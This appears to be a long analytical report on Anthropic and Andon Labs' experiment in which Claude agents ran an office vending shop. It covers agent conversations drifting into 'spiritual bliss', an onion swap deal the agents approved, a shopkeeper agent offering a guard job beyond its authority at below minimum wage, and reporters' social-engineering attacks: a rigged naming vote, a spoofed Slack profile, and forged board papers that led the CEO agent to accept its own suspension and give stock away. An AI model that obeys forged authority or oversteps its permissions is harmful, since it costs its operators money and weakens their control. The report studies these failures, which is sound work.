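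These conversations had no boss, no shop and no revenue target. Anthropic's automated safety tests are a closer comparison, because the model had a specific task or role. This reduced the drift but did not prevent it, and the model still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of the tests. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network for an auditor that was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and ended with fragments of Buddhist verse.

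The 13% figure may not apply to the shop, because those tests used another model and the shop's agents could talk for far longer than 50 turns. Anthropic does not say how many messages the agents sent, but at one a minute, 12 hours and 47 minutes would allow 767.

Anthropic's report on the shop says only that the overnight conversations might remind readers of the "spiritual bliss" in conversations between two instances of Opus 4. Both included growing affirmations, talk of eternity and emojis, but Seymour Cash and Claudius were celebrating sales, while the Opus 4 pairs were discussing consciousness.

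The best-known explanation is a feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) proposes that training gave Claude a slight lean towards the outlook of "kind of a hippie". When two copies talk, each responds to the other's lean, so a tiny bias builds up. If each message were 5% more effusive than the one before, the tone would be about a fifth stronger after four messages, which a customer would hardly notice, but more than 130 times as strong after 100.

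Real conversations can't grow like this forever, and they settle into repetition. But the loop would explain why the agents wrote more grandly to each other than to customers, whose questions about snacks regularly interrupted it. If an agent can amplify its own alarm, the loop also fits the nuclear payment crisis, though the initial tendency there was towards panic rather than bliss. Petersson guessed that long conversations bring out the helpful assistant underneath both roles.

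### Newer Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, varying the wording of the instruction to act freely. This time the models included Sonnet 4, which the shop had used. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations. Sonnet 4 also favoured the same cosmic emojis as the Opus models of its generation, including the glowing star that Seymour Cash put next to "eternal transcendence".

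The endings changed from one generation to the next:

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols, celebratory emojis | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The first of these endings closely resembles the shop's messages, and Anthropic found that it disappeared entirely starting with the 4.5 generation. The newer models still had trouble stopping. In one exchange, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept saying goodbye. Some pairs set themselves a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic concluded that all the models lacked direction when nothing outside the conversation gave them an objective.

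Seymour Cash was supposed to provide that objective. But its goals reached Claudius through the same channel as the rest of their conversation, and by the end of the $527 night the sales figure had become another thing to praise. A new order or a customer complaint would have given the agents something to respond to that neither had written.

### Other companies' models and mixed pairs

Models other than Claude also show this drift. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached a spiritual or symbolic phase within the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

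The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic, which no longer found the bliss ending in models of that generation. Much of the difference probably comes from how the ending was defined. Anthropic counted endings full of capitals and infinity symbols. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a language model sort each conversation into one of six phases, and they counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". A quiet exchange of symbols could meet their definition but not Anthropic's. The prompts also differed, and there were only five conversations per model.

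Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models the finished conversations as context and then asked them for dangerous scientific information. After this exposure to drift, the models with room for improvement gave safe responses more often than before, though GPT-4.1 nano barely changed. The spiritual talk may have had little to do with this, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer. The study did not test business decisions, so a night of spiritual talk could still have made Seymour Cash more lenient about refunds the next morning.

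The shop gave the two copies opposing jobs, which none of these experiments did. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) came closer, with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One agent received instructions and arguments for supporting a claim, and the other for opposing it. The two agents ran on the same model in some debates and on different models in others.

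Ko and Geiping converted each reply to numbers, much as Andon Labs had done with the shop's messages, and looked at where the debates ended up. Debates between copies of one model ended in a region typical of that model, even when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", so the opposing roles did not create these regions. The separate regions show that debates on one model tend to develop a common manner, whatever the debaters' roles. They do not show that the supporter and the opponent came to agree, because Ko and Geiping averaged the two sides' final replies when they compared models.

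When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. Some models moved further than others. On a scale from 0 (the model stayed where it ends up with its own copy) to 1 (it went all the way to its partner's usual region), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Models also influenced how their partners spoke. Partners of Claude Haiku began commenting on the conversation itself, while partners of Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 flattered more.

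A CEO from another company's model family might therefore have broken the loop or joined it. An easily led model could have ended up writing like Claudius, and a flattering one could have made Claudius worse. In Ko and Geiping's debates about policy, Grok 4.1 held its assigned strong stance throughout, while the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had been given. For the office shop, a CEO's ability to hold its position may matter more than which company made the model. But Ko and Geiping did not measure whether either debater made better decisions.

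### What stopped the night talk

Anthropic says it eventually solved some of the CEO's problems, including the spiritual rambling at night, with "more aggressive prompting". It did not publish the new prompt or count the overnight conversations before and after the change. Still, the fix suggests that the drift was a strong tendency that new instructions could override without retraining.

The wording and strength of a prompt seem to matter. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that one-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher" hardly changed the models' basic beliefs about the world, and that a long conversation changed more of their stated positions than an identity sentence did. But a 171-word prompt based on four contemplative principles changed more than half of the positions in their survey. Seymour Cash already had a forceful prompt when the night talk began, so force alone was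 not enough to prevent it. An instruction to put profit first does not cover when to stop talking after the day's business is done.

A change of model may partly explain the improvement. The shop moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during phase two, and Anthropic's later experiment found no bliss endings in the 4.5 generation. Anthropic does not say whether the new prompt came before or after the switch. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that copies of Sonnet 4.5 still drifted into spiritual talk when they had no task, which is evidence against the model change being the whole explanation.

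The rambling could also stop without the CEO becoming a better judge of the business, because an agent can stay on topic and still approve a bad refund. Letting the agents end the conversation might have been a simpler remedy for the rambling alone. When Anthropic gave pairs of Opus 4 that option in its 2025 experiment, they discussed consciousness, thanked each other and stopped after about seven turns, usually before the bliss began.

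## The onion contract and the shoplifting report: two legal mistakes

The agents' overnight conversations drifted when they had little to do. The agents also came close to breaking the law twice while handling ordinary requests from staff, before a colleague stepped in. Claudius and the CEO, Seymour Cash, both went along with a contract for onions, the clearest published example of a mistake that neither agent caught. In the other case, Claudius handled a shoplifting report on its own.

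### The terms of the onion contract

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius whether it would consider a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic says neither agent saw a problem. Seymour Cash told the engineer that it loved the innovative approach, called the price lock "Brilliant!" and set out terms.

The CEO's message listed two wholesalers. One sold onions in bulk for 50 to 80 cents a pound, and the other gave prices only on request. Seymour Cash took 65 cents, the middle of the first wholesaler's range, as the fixed price for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier in January. If they cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

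| January price per pound | Engineer pays the supplier | Settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays the engineer $60 |
| $0.90 | $360 | Shop pays the engineer $100 |

The engineer spends $260 in every row. The shop's profit or loss is 400 × (0.65 − P) dollars, where P is the January price, so the shop is $4 worse off for each cent the price rises.

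### A bet without a fee

The contract would have guaranteed the engineer a price by moving the risk of price changes to the shop. Many businesses offer this, but they normally charge for it or hedge, which means holding something that gains value when the contract loses it. The shop could have hedged by getting a supplier to promise it 400 pounds in January at 65 cents a pound. The draft by Seymour Cash, the CEO, included neither a fee nor a hedge. Cash planned to get exact quotes from both wholesalers, but only to set the fixed price more precisely.

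If 65 cents was a fair forecast of the January price, the shop would have broken even on average. It could gain at most $260, if onions became free, while its possible loss had no upper limit. But 65 cents was just the midpoint of one wholesaler's price range, not really a forecast. Guessing onion prices is also risky, since in the 2000s they swung more than corn or oil prices.

The terms also left "actual price" undefined. An engineer who bought premium onions at $2 a pound could have claimed $540 from the shop, more than it took in on a good day. The shop offered to cover everything above 65 cents, so the engineer had no reason to look for a cheap supplier, and someone on the staff might well have noticed this.

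Under the CEO's own 50% margin rule, onions that cost 65 cents a pound would sell for at least $1.30 a pound, and 400 pounds would bring in $520, half of it profit. The engineer would probably have refused that price, and the shop would have lost nothing. Instead the CEO offered a deal with no expected profit and suggested using the same arrangement for other bulk purchases.

Within the wholesaler's quoted range, the shop could lose at most $60. A shopkeeper might accept that loss to please a regular customer, but Seymour Cash did not present the contract as a favour. It wrote down the condition under which the shop would lose money and did not estimate how much.

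### What the Onion Futures Act prohibits

Another staff member then told the agents that the contract would break the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. A futures contract is a standardized agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

In 1955 onion futures made up a fifth of the trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. That autumn two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, gained control of nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then bet that the price would fall and flooded the market. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to 10 cents by the following March. The two men made millions, and many onion farmers went bankrupt. Congress responded by banning onion futures, and President Eisenhower signed the ban in August 1958.

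Anthropic says that the Act "very specifically bans contracts of this nature", but the Act's wording leaves room for doubt. The Act, now in Title 7 (Agriculture) of the U.S. Code, forbids contracts to sell onions for future delivery if the parties make them "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade". Breaking it is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $5,000.

The U.S. Code defines a board of trade as an organised exchange or other trading facility. A trading facility is, roughly, a place or system where many participants can trade by accepting bids and offers open to many others. The definition excludes electronic systems that merely let two parties negotiate a deal by exchanging messages, which fairly describes how the engineer and the agents were using Slack. On this reading, the 1958 ban does not cover a private contract between one engineer and an office shop.

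The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, took a similar position in a rule of July 2011. It left the ban on exchange trading in place but wrote that onion swaps "would seem to be permissible". In a commodity swap, two parties exchange payments that depend on the price of a good, without either delivering the good. Seymour Cash's draft looks much like a swap, since the shop would never have owned or delivered an onion.

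However, a separate provision of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone except an "eligible contract participant" to enter into a swap outside a designated exchange. A company can qualify with more than $10 million in assets, or with a net worth above $1 million if the swap relates to its business. An individual needs more than $10 million in discretionary investments, or more than $5 million if the swap protects against a risk on something the person owns or owes. If the engineer was not that rich, the contract was probably unlawful, though not under the provision the agents heard about. The shop's status was also unclear, because its bank account was only an entry in Andon Labs' database.

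Seymour Cash may have created this problem itself when it removed delivery from the deal, which left only a bet on the price. The engineer had asked about buying onions in January at a fixed price, which could have been an ordinary sale with later delivery. The code excludes such sales from "future delivery", and also from "swap" as long as the parties intend the goods to change hands. Its definition of a commodity leaves out onions, so a lawyer could argue about how well these exclusions fit. If the shop had bought 400 pounds of onions and handed them over in January, the deal would have resembled the pre-orders it already took for specialty goods.

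### The cancellation

Once Seymour Cash heard about the Act, it cancelled the plan, apologised for "the initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal bulk sourcing. This was sensible, because the contract offered no expected profit and even a small chance of breaking federal law was a good reason to drop it. The staff member had also given it a new fact, not just another plea.

Anthropic published no evidence that either agent looked up the Act before accepting the colleague's account of it. A quick search would have turned up the wording about boards of trade. Seymour Cash's apology dealt only with the law and didn't mention that the shop had been about to take on a price risk for free, so it may never have noticed the risk. If another colleague had replied that the Act covers only exchanges, Seymour Cash might have revived the deal on the same terms.

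### Billing the thieves and hiring a guard

The shoplifting case began when a member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people had taken items from its fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so it could message the thieves and demand payment, but it had no way to find out who they were.

Claudius then asked the person who had reported the thefts to become the shop's security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. Another colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

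The incident has no published date, but phase two fell largely in 2025. California's minimum wage that year was $16.50 an hour, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025). San Francisco's was higher, at $18.67 until the end of June and $19.18 from July, according to the San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Historical San Francisco Minimum Wage Rates*. Claudius's offer of $10 an hour was therefore a little over half the city's minimum. San Francisco employers could last legally pay most workers that rate in 2011.

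Claudius may have based the idea of hiring a guard on its phase-one arrangement for hiring people from Andon Labs by the hour. It does not seem to have worked out whether the shop could afford one. At a 50% margin, the shop needed $20 of sales to pay for each hour of guarding at $10, or about $38 at San Francisco's minimum wage. On a day when the shop met its sales target of about $197, five hours at the minimum wage would have used up nearly all the gross profit.

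Claudius also believed the theft report without checking it. Claudius had an inventory system, so it could have asked someone to count the stock and compared the count with its sales records. That would have been an easy way to find out whether anything was missing or the report was another prank. Offering a paid job to the only witness also gave other employees a reason to report thefts.

When the colleague objected, Claudius backed down and added that the hire "would need CEO approval anyway". So it knew about the chain of command. The CEO's approval rule covered all financial decisions, including hourly wages. In Anthropic's account, Claudius mentioned the CEO only after someone had challenged the offer, when the approval rule was a convenient way out of the conversation, though it may have meant to agree on a figure first and then ask, as a human shop manager might.

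Nothing in that account suggests that Claudius consulted Seymour Cash, though it knew how to, since it often asked the CEO for leniency towards customers. The case is therefore not evidence of the CEO's judgment. The CEO might have refused, or might have approved of the security initiative and raised the wage. The case shows a weakness in relying on a manager's approval, because the manager can review only what the shopkeeper brings to it.

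### An obscure law and an ordinary business risk

The fact that both agents missed the Onion Futures Act is weak evidence that they thought alike. Most people who run a lunchroom shop have never heard of the Act. Two human managers with very different temperaments could both have missed it, and a CEO agent built on another company's model could have missed it too.

The agents may have failed to use knowledge they already had when a customer asked for an onion contract. People who write about finance like to cite the onion ban as trivia, so it was very probably in the model's training data. The wage offer looks like the same kind of failure, since general knowledge is enough to recognise that $10 an hour is too little in San Francisco. A fresh copy of the same model might have caught both mistakes if instructed to list the legal problems in each plan, but neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash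 had that job.

The price risk is better evidence of a shared blind spot. Either agent could have noticed it without legal knowledge by asking what the shop would owe if onions became more expensive, and the CEO had already written down the rule for working that out. The CEO's profit-first role should also have helped it avoid this mistake, but it made the same decision as Claudius despite its different instructions.

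Anthropic published the CEO's messages about the onions but none of Claudius's, and wrote only one sentence about the shopkeeper's part, reporting that it saw no issue. The CEO, Seymour Cash, also wrote to the engineer directly and designed the contract, so it was acting as a second salesperson. It might have been more critical if Claudius had sent it finished terms to approve. Any two reviewers will also sometimes approve the same bad deal. To tell whether these two did so unusually often, Andon Labs would need to check the other risky proposals in its logs, including any that the CEO turned down.

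## Attempts to replace the CEO: the office naming vote and the newsroom's forged board papers

The agents took staff at their word about onion law and the minimum wage, and they were nearly as trusting of claims about who ran the shop. An Anthropic employee briefly became Claudius's chief executive after an election meant only to choose a name. Months later, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter used forged board papers to get Seymour Cash to accept its own suspension.

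### The vote to name the CEO

Before the CEO agent started work, Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold an election to name the agent. Petersson told Latent Space that the thread ran to hundreds of messages. One man proposed "Jimmy Apples" and persuaded Claudius that he was talking to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and that every Apple employee had voted for it. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for the name and called this revolutionary for democracy.

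Claudius had grounds to reject these votes even if it believed the story about Tim Cook, because Apple's employees had no say in who managed a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. One of the podcast's hosts put Anthropic's staff at 4,000 a year later, and even by that figure "Jimmy Apples" had about 41 votes for every person at the company.

Anthropic describes a more believable bloc of votes. An employee named Mihir suggested calling the CEO "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. These voters were real people at the right company, so Claudius could have asked them to post their votes in the thread.

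The colleague next proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then seems to have lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business. Petersson remembered a more deliberate trick, in which Mihir told Claudius that the election was for CEO, put himself forward and got his friends to vote for him.

In both accounts, Claudius miscounted the votes and misunderstood the purpose of the election. The miscounting is easy to fix, for example by allowing one vote per Slack account. But even a correct count of votes for "Big Mihir" would only have chosen a name. Andon Labs had asked Claudius to run a poll, and Claudius treated the result as an appointment to a job it had no authority to fill.

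The accounts also differ on how Mihir's time in office ended. Anthropic says that the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash, whom they had already lined up. Petersson, who could not remember how Seymour Cash got the job, said that the human CEO resigned the next day. Both accounts could be true if the overseers asked for the resignation. Anthropic's version was probably written closer to the event, while Petersson was telling a funny story from memory about a year later.

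Either way, a person ended the episode, and Claudius does not seem to have noticed its own mistake. Neither account describes any orders Mihir gave as CEO, so it is unclear whether the title gave him any power over prices or stock. The episode tested only Claudius, since Seymour Cash had not yet started as CEO and there was no other agent to question Apple's part in the vote.

### Customers who gained authority elsewhere

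Another shop agent was, like Claudius, careless about authority. Andon Labs saw an agent at one of its machines create its own board of directors and appoint a trusted customer as chairman. Andon Labs does not say whether that agent had a CEO above it. If it did, the customer would have outranked the CEO on paper, even though no agent had disobeyed an order.

Other customers exploited Andon Labs' link to Slack, which showed the agents only users' names, so the agents couldn't tell apart two people with the same name. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a person still had to complete each purchase.

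Better judgment would have helped more with the election than with the copied profile. The agent had no reliable way to tell the real employee from the fake one, although the $5 price should have made it suspicious no matter who was asking. In the election, Claudius had enough information to reject 164,000 votes from another company.

### The newsroom shop without a CEO

By autumn 2025 Anthropic's staff had been trying to trick Claudius for months and were doing it less. Anthropic wanted to try the shop in a hostile setting that it did not control, so it let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. About 70 journalists took part over three weeks, and the shop started with a balance of $1,000. Joanna Stern wrote about the test in the *Journal*.

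The reporters began with the phase-one set-up, in which Claudius worked alone on Sonnet 3.7. In *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, an account of the test for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins describes Claudius as strict at first. It told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Claudius became much less strict once the Slack channel was open to the wider newsroom. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with it and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours on a Monday when everything in the machine would be free, supposedly as an experiment in supply and demand without prices.

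Another journalist then convinced Claudius that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's rules, and prices fell to zero again. Claudius could have checked this claim about company policy with somebody in charge. The supposed rule could also have cost more than Long's idea, because it had no end date, while her promotion was due to end after lunch.

Claudius also moved beyond snacks, ordering wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5 it had sworn never to buy. According to Wilkins, a person had to approve orders at first, and later Claudius could spend up to $80 without approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so a person presumably approved it under either rule. The human check on purchases was evidently lax, perhaps because people wanted to see what would happen.

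Stern reports that this version ended more than $1,000 in debt, so Claudius had lost at least its entire starting balance. Wilkins instead reports a debt of about $1,000 at the end of the whole test. Stern's order of events is more reliable, since she was reporting on her own newsroom and Wilkins retells the test as a single run with both agents present from the start.

### Seymour Cash ends the free promotion

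For the second attempt, Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80, and answered to the CEO, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash soon found that goods were going for free. It stopped the promotion and announced that it would wait for sales to come in and watch the revenue.

This is the best published example of Seymour Cash doing the job that Andon Labs created it for. In Anthropic's offices it had approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests for leniency, but here it ended a giveaway. It met the first part of the yardstick because it acted on a problem that Claudius had allowed to continue.

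It was also an easy case, because an agent instructed to put profit first could see from the zero prices that the shop would earn nothing. There is no customer with a sad story in the published message, and no plea from Claudius on a customer's behalf. It is unknown whether Claudius would have ended the promotion itself on Sonnet 4.5, perhaps after a reminder about profit from Andon Labs.

### The forged board papers

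Long came back with forged documents from "the board". According to the papers, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to make decisions and ordered a temporary halt to all for-profit vending. The halt would make the goods free, and the suspension would remove the one agent likely to object.

Stern's article sets out what the agents did next:

1. Claudius took the papers to Seymour Cash and called them a likely fraud.
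2. Seymour Cash demanded confirmation.
3. The two agents talked the matter over.
4. Seymour Cash accepted the suspension, and everything in the machine became free again.

Neither agent noticed the risk in the onion contract. In the discount discussions that Backlund described, Seymour Cash began with the right answer, but Claudius persuaded it to change its position. Here both agents began with the right answer, but by the end of their conversation neither was acting on it, even though a mistake would empty the machine.

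Sonnet 4.5 knew enough to suspect forged papers, and both copies of it said so or acted accordingly, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain what the CEO did. The CEO failed on the second question of the yardstick, whether it held its view after discussion. This is the clearest case on record because the right view is hardly open to dispute.

Nobody published the messages between the refusal and the surrender, and several different conversations could have led to that outcome. Claudius may have changed its mind first and persuaded the CEO. Seymour Cash may have begun to doubt its own authority, with Claudius merely agreeing. Or Long or a colleague may have sent something that looked like the confirmation the CEO had asked for. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up, which is compatible with any of these.

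The agents' change of mind is a little easier to defend if they received more forged evidence, since a manager should respond to new facts. But someone who can forge one document can usually forge another, so confirmation is useful only if it comes through a channel the forger can't write to, such as a message from Andon Labs through an account the software has verified. Shop agents could ask Andon Labs for guidance, as the agent that offered a Cybertruck for $1 had done once it saw that it was in trouble.

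### Why waiting was the better choice

The agents could decide whether to obey the papers without being sure they were fake, by comparing the expected costs of obeying and waiting. Suppose the goods in the machine had cost the shop $300 and would all be taken if the price fell to zero, and that ignoring a genuine order for one day would cost $50 in refunds and apologies. If p is the chance that the papers are genuine, obeying immediately has an expected cost of 300 × (1 − p) dollars, and waiting a day has an expected cost of 50 × p dollars. Obeying is cheaper only if p is above about 86%.

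The dollar figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because a shop can refund a day's sales much more easily than it can recover snacks from 70 journalists. Claudius had called the papers a likely fraud, which puts the chance that they were genuine below half, so it would have needed strong new evidence to justify obeying.

The papers also challenged Seymour Cash's authority to review them. A CEO can refuse a discount request because the request doesn't dispute its authority. According to the papers, Seymour Cash no longer had the authority to refuse anything, so rejecting them meant using a power that the board had supposedly taken away. A human chief executive in this position would call a board member and keep running the business in the meantime.

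Seymour Cash demanded confirmation, but it also needed to keep prices unchanged until the confirmation arrived. A fixed rule could have served the same purpose without requiring any judgment, for example a rule that no document received through a customer can change who runs the shop.

### Later tests of gullibility

Anthropic later tested how well Claude models cope with liars, in experiments published in August 2026. A model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest scouts' reports. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models in the test fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

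Claudius did better than this in one respect, because it suspected the board papers without being warned. What followed more closely resembles another Anthropic experiment, in which groups of four agents running on the same model often voted for the wrong option even though the members together had the facts they needed. In the newsroom, though, both agents already had the suspicion they needed before they dropped it.

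An Andon Labs agent was also given a forged document in 2026, but rejected it. Before a conference that June, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to break the agent, called Vendo, which was buying supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that one editor had Claude write a fake letter on a hotel's letterhead, mentioning senior *Fortune* staff by name, to make a request look officially approved.

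This does not prove that one newer agent beats two older ones, because Lichtenberg does not name Vendo's model and the requests may have differed. The journalists had been asking Vendo for things like firearms and marijuana. If the letter was meant to authorise something of that kind, Vendo could have turned it down because of the goods, without noticing that the letter was fake. Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items even in phase one. The newsroom's board papers asked for free snacks, which no safety training teaches a model to refuse.

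### Why the newsroom test cannot isolate the CEO's effect

The *Journal*'s test looks like the comparison that Anthropic never ran in its own offices, with one shop that had no CEO and another that did. But the model changed at the same time as the management. To separate the two, the newsroom would have needed four shops, and it had two of them:

| Model | Claudius alone | Claudius with Seymour Cash |
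| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Goods free, more than $1,000 in the red | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Free promotion stopped, then goods free after the forged papers |

The most useful missing comparison is a shop run by Claudius alone on Sonnet 4.5. If Claudius had still ended the free promotion, the newer model would deserve the credit. If it had rejected the board papers as fraudulent and not changed its mind, the conversation with Seymour Cash would look like the cause of the collapse, and Claudius would have been safer without a CEO.

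The shop with the CEO also had phase two's better tools and instructions, which should have made it harder to fool. But the journalists had spent the previous round learning how to fool Claudius. Long had tried economics in her first campaign and came back with legal paperwork, so Seymour Cash faced a more practised opponent than Claudius had at the start.

Each shop also had only one run. The second shop's collapse depended on one reporter thinking of forging board papers, which nobody in another newsroom might have done. One run can show that the CEO could be talked out of a correct suspicion, but not how often that would happen.

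Wilkins reports that Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, nonetheless called the newsroom test "enormous progress". He may have meant that Claudius could now source goods and keep a shop going for weeks. There is little evidence that it got better at resisting customers who lie, since both shops ended up giving everything away.

### A stable hierarchy that outsiders could rewrite

By August 2025, after months with its three-agent team, Andon Labs had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO, and it called the balance of power between the agents surprisingly stable. None of its agents had refused maintenance or a shutdown either.

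This is good evidence against open rebellion, which Andon Labs was looking for and which would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence that the operations agents always followed the rules. If a shopkeeper quietly grants a small credit without asking, a monitor that sees only a short stretch of messages may not recognise it as a breach. Claudius also began negotiating the security guard's wage before mentioning that the CEO would have to approve it. Andon Labs might not count that as sidestepping, because the CEO had not yet decided anything.

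Claudius also deferred to the CEO, Seymour Cash, when Long gave it the forged papers. It could have obeyed them immediately, since according to them Seymour Cash no longer had any authority. Instead it took them to the CEO, and the goods became free only after the CEO relented. The shop gave away its stock even though the chain of command worked as Andon Labs had designed it.

The agents learned who was in charge mostly from their written instructions and Slack messages. Claudius deferred to Seymour Cash because its instructions described a CEO above it. It accepted Mihir as CEO because of messages about an election, and both agents eventually accepted the authority of a board that existed only in Long's documents. Customers could not edit the agents' instructions, but they could add messages to the conversation, and some of those messages changed whom the agents treated as in charge.

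Making the agents more obedient to their superiors would not have fixed this and could have made it worse, because forged board papers make it easier to steal from an agent that obeys its board without question. Making the agents more suspicious of everybody also has a drawback, since Claudius might then doubt genuine instructions from Seymour Cash or Andon Labs.

It would be safer if people could not change some decisions by talking to the agents. After the naming vote, Anthropic and Andon Labs could put Seymour Cash in charge because they controlled the agents' instructions and software, and votes in Slack could not change that. Similarly, the MacBook buyers failed because a person had to complete the purchase. But a human check on purchases does not protect snacks already in the machine, which customers could take once the agents set the price to zero. If the software had refused any price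 below cost, Long would have needed to persuade a programmer as well as two agents.

Software can also help agents tell their operators from everybody else, which they must do to respond properly to an attempt to replace them. One of the *Fortune* journalists asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Lichtenberg reports that it refused. Refusing was right if the journalist had no authority over Vendo, but it would be a serious problem if Andon Labs made the same request and Vendo refused.

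## The merchandise agent and the written procedures: additions that helped

Adding Clothius, the merchandise agent, and requiring Claudius to research a product before quoting a price seem to have helped the shop more than the CEO did. Clothius was also a copy of Claude, so a second copy can evidently be useful, but its job never required it to disagree with Claudius.

### What Clothius made and sold

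Petersson told Latent Space that merchandise was one of the most common requests, so Andon Labs made an agent for it. They called it Clothius Garnet, a play on "clothes" and on Claudius Sonnet, the shopkeeper's full name. Clothius designed custom T-shirts, hats and socks at the staff's request.

According to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's sales chart, T-shirts had a margin of over 40%, similar to the best-selling stress balls, while hats with the shop's name, Vendings and Stuff, lost 50%. If these are percentages of the selling price, a $10 stress ball earned about $4 and a $10 hat lost $5, so the shop needed the profit from five stress balls to cover the loss on four hats.

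Anthropic is not sure why the hats were so cheap. A shop might sell branded hats at a loss as advertising, but Anthropic does not report that Clothius gave this reason. The sales look much like Claudius's below-cost sales of metal cubes in phase one.

Clothius made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, though not all. This became much easier when Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself, so people deserve part of the credit. Anthropic does not say whether the shop paid for the machine. If it didn't, the cubes were less profitable than they appear.

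Clothius also had an easier product to sell. Staff could get Coke Zero free from a nearby fridge, but they had few other places to order a T-shirt with their own joke on it. A designer is also supposed to give customers exactly what they ask for, a habit that cost Claudius money when customers asked for lower prices.

### Dividing the work and checking the work

Anthropic thinks Clothius was a more successful addition than the CEO partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Claudius could then concentrate on selling food and drinks.

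In the video that Learning Library transcribes, the staff also describe the CEO, Seymour Cash, as a "division of labor". But Seymour Cash also had to supervise Claudius. When two agents divide the work, each decision belongs to one of them, which can help if the new agent has different tools or if each agent has less to keep track of. A supervisor considers the same decisions as the agent it supervises, so it helps only if it notices or weighs something differently.

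Suppose one agent handles 100 requests and gets 20 wrong because it has too much to keep track of (these numbers are invented). Two copies handling 50 requests each might get only 6 wrong each, or 12 in all. Sharing the same weaknesses wouldn't change that total, because no request goes to both copies. If the second copy instead reviewed the first one's 100 decisions and had the same blind spots, it would miss all 20 mistakes.

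So Clothius's success is not evidence that its judgment differed from Claudius's. Anthropic does not describe Clothius reviewing Claudius's prices or objecting to a refund. Claudius might have sold just as many stress balls with the same design tools and a separate conversation to use them in.

A narrow job may also help an agent recognise a strange request. A speaker in the video says the team had misjudged how bad the agents were at spotting anything weird. The speaker adds that an agent is easier to keep in its role when it can tell that something is outside its normal work.

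Andon Labs describes a customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million and asked for new language-processing algorithms. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it. An agent that made only T-shirts and stress balls would have had a simpler reason to decline than a shopkeeper that sourced almost anything, because the request would have been clearly outside its job.

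### Many branches of one shopkeeper

The parallel branches of Claudius divided the work without being assigned roles. Each handled one Slack thread, and they shared some memory. They had the same weights, title, and apparently instructions, but each had a different conversation in its context. A branch working on one customer's order didn't have many others in its context, so it should have been less likely to mix them up.

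Separate conversations should also keep a problem in one from spreading to the others. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that in phase one, Claudius's belief that it was human began in an exchange with Backlund and spread to its simultaneous conversations with customers. With branches, a customer asking about a tungsten cube would have reached a copy that had never read that exchange. The belief could still have spread if a branch had saved it to the shared memory.

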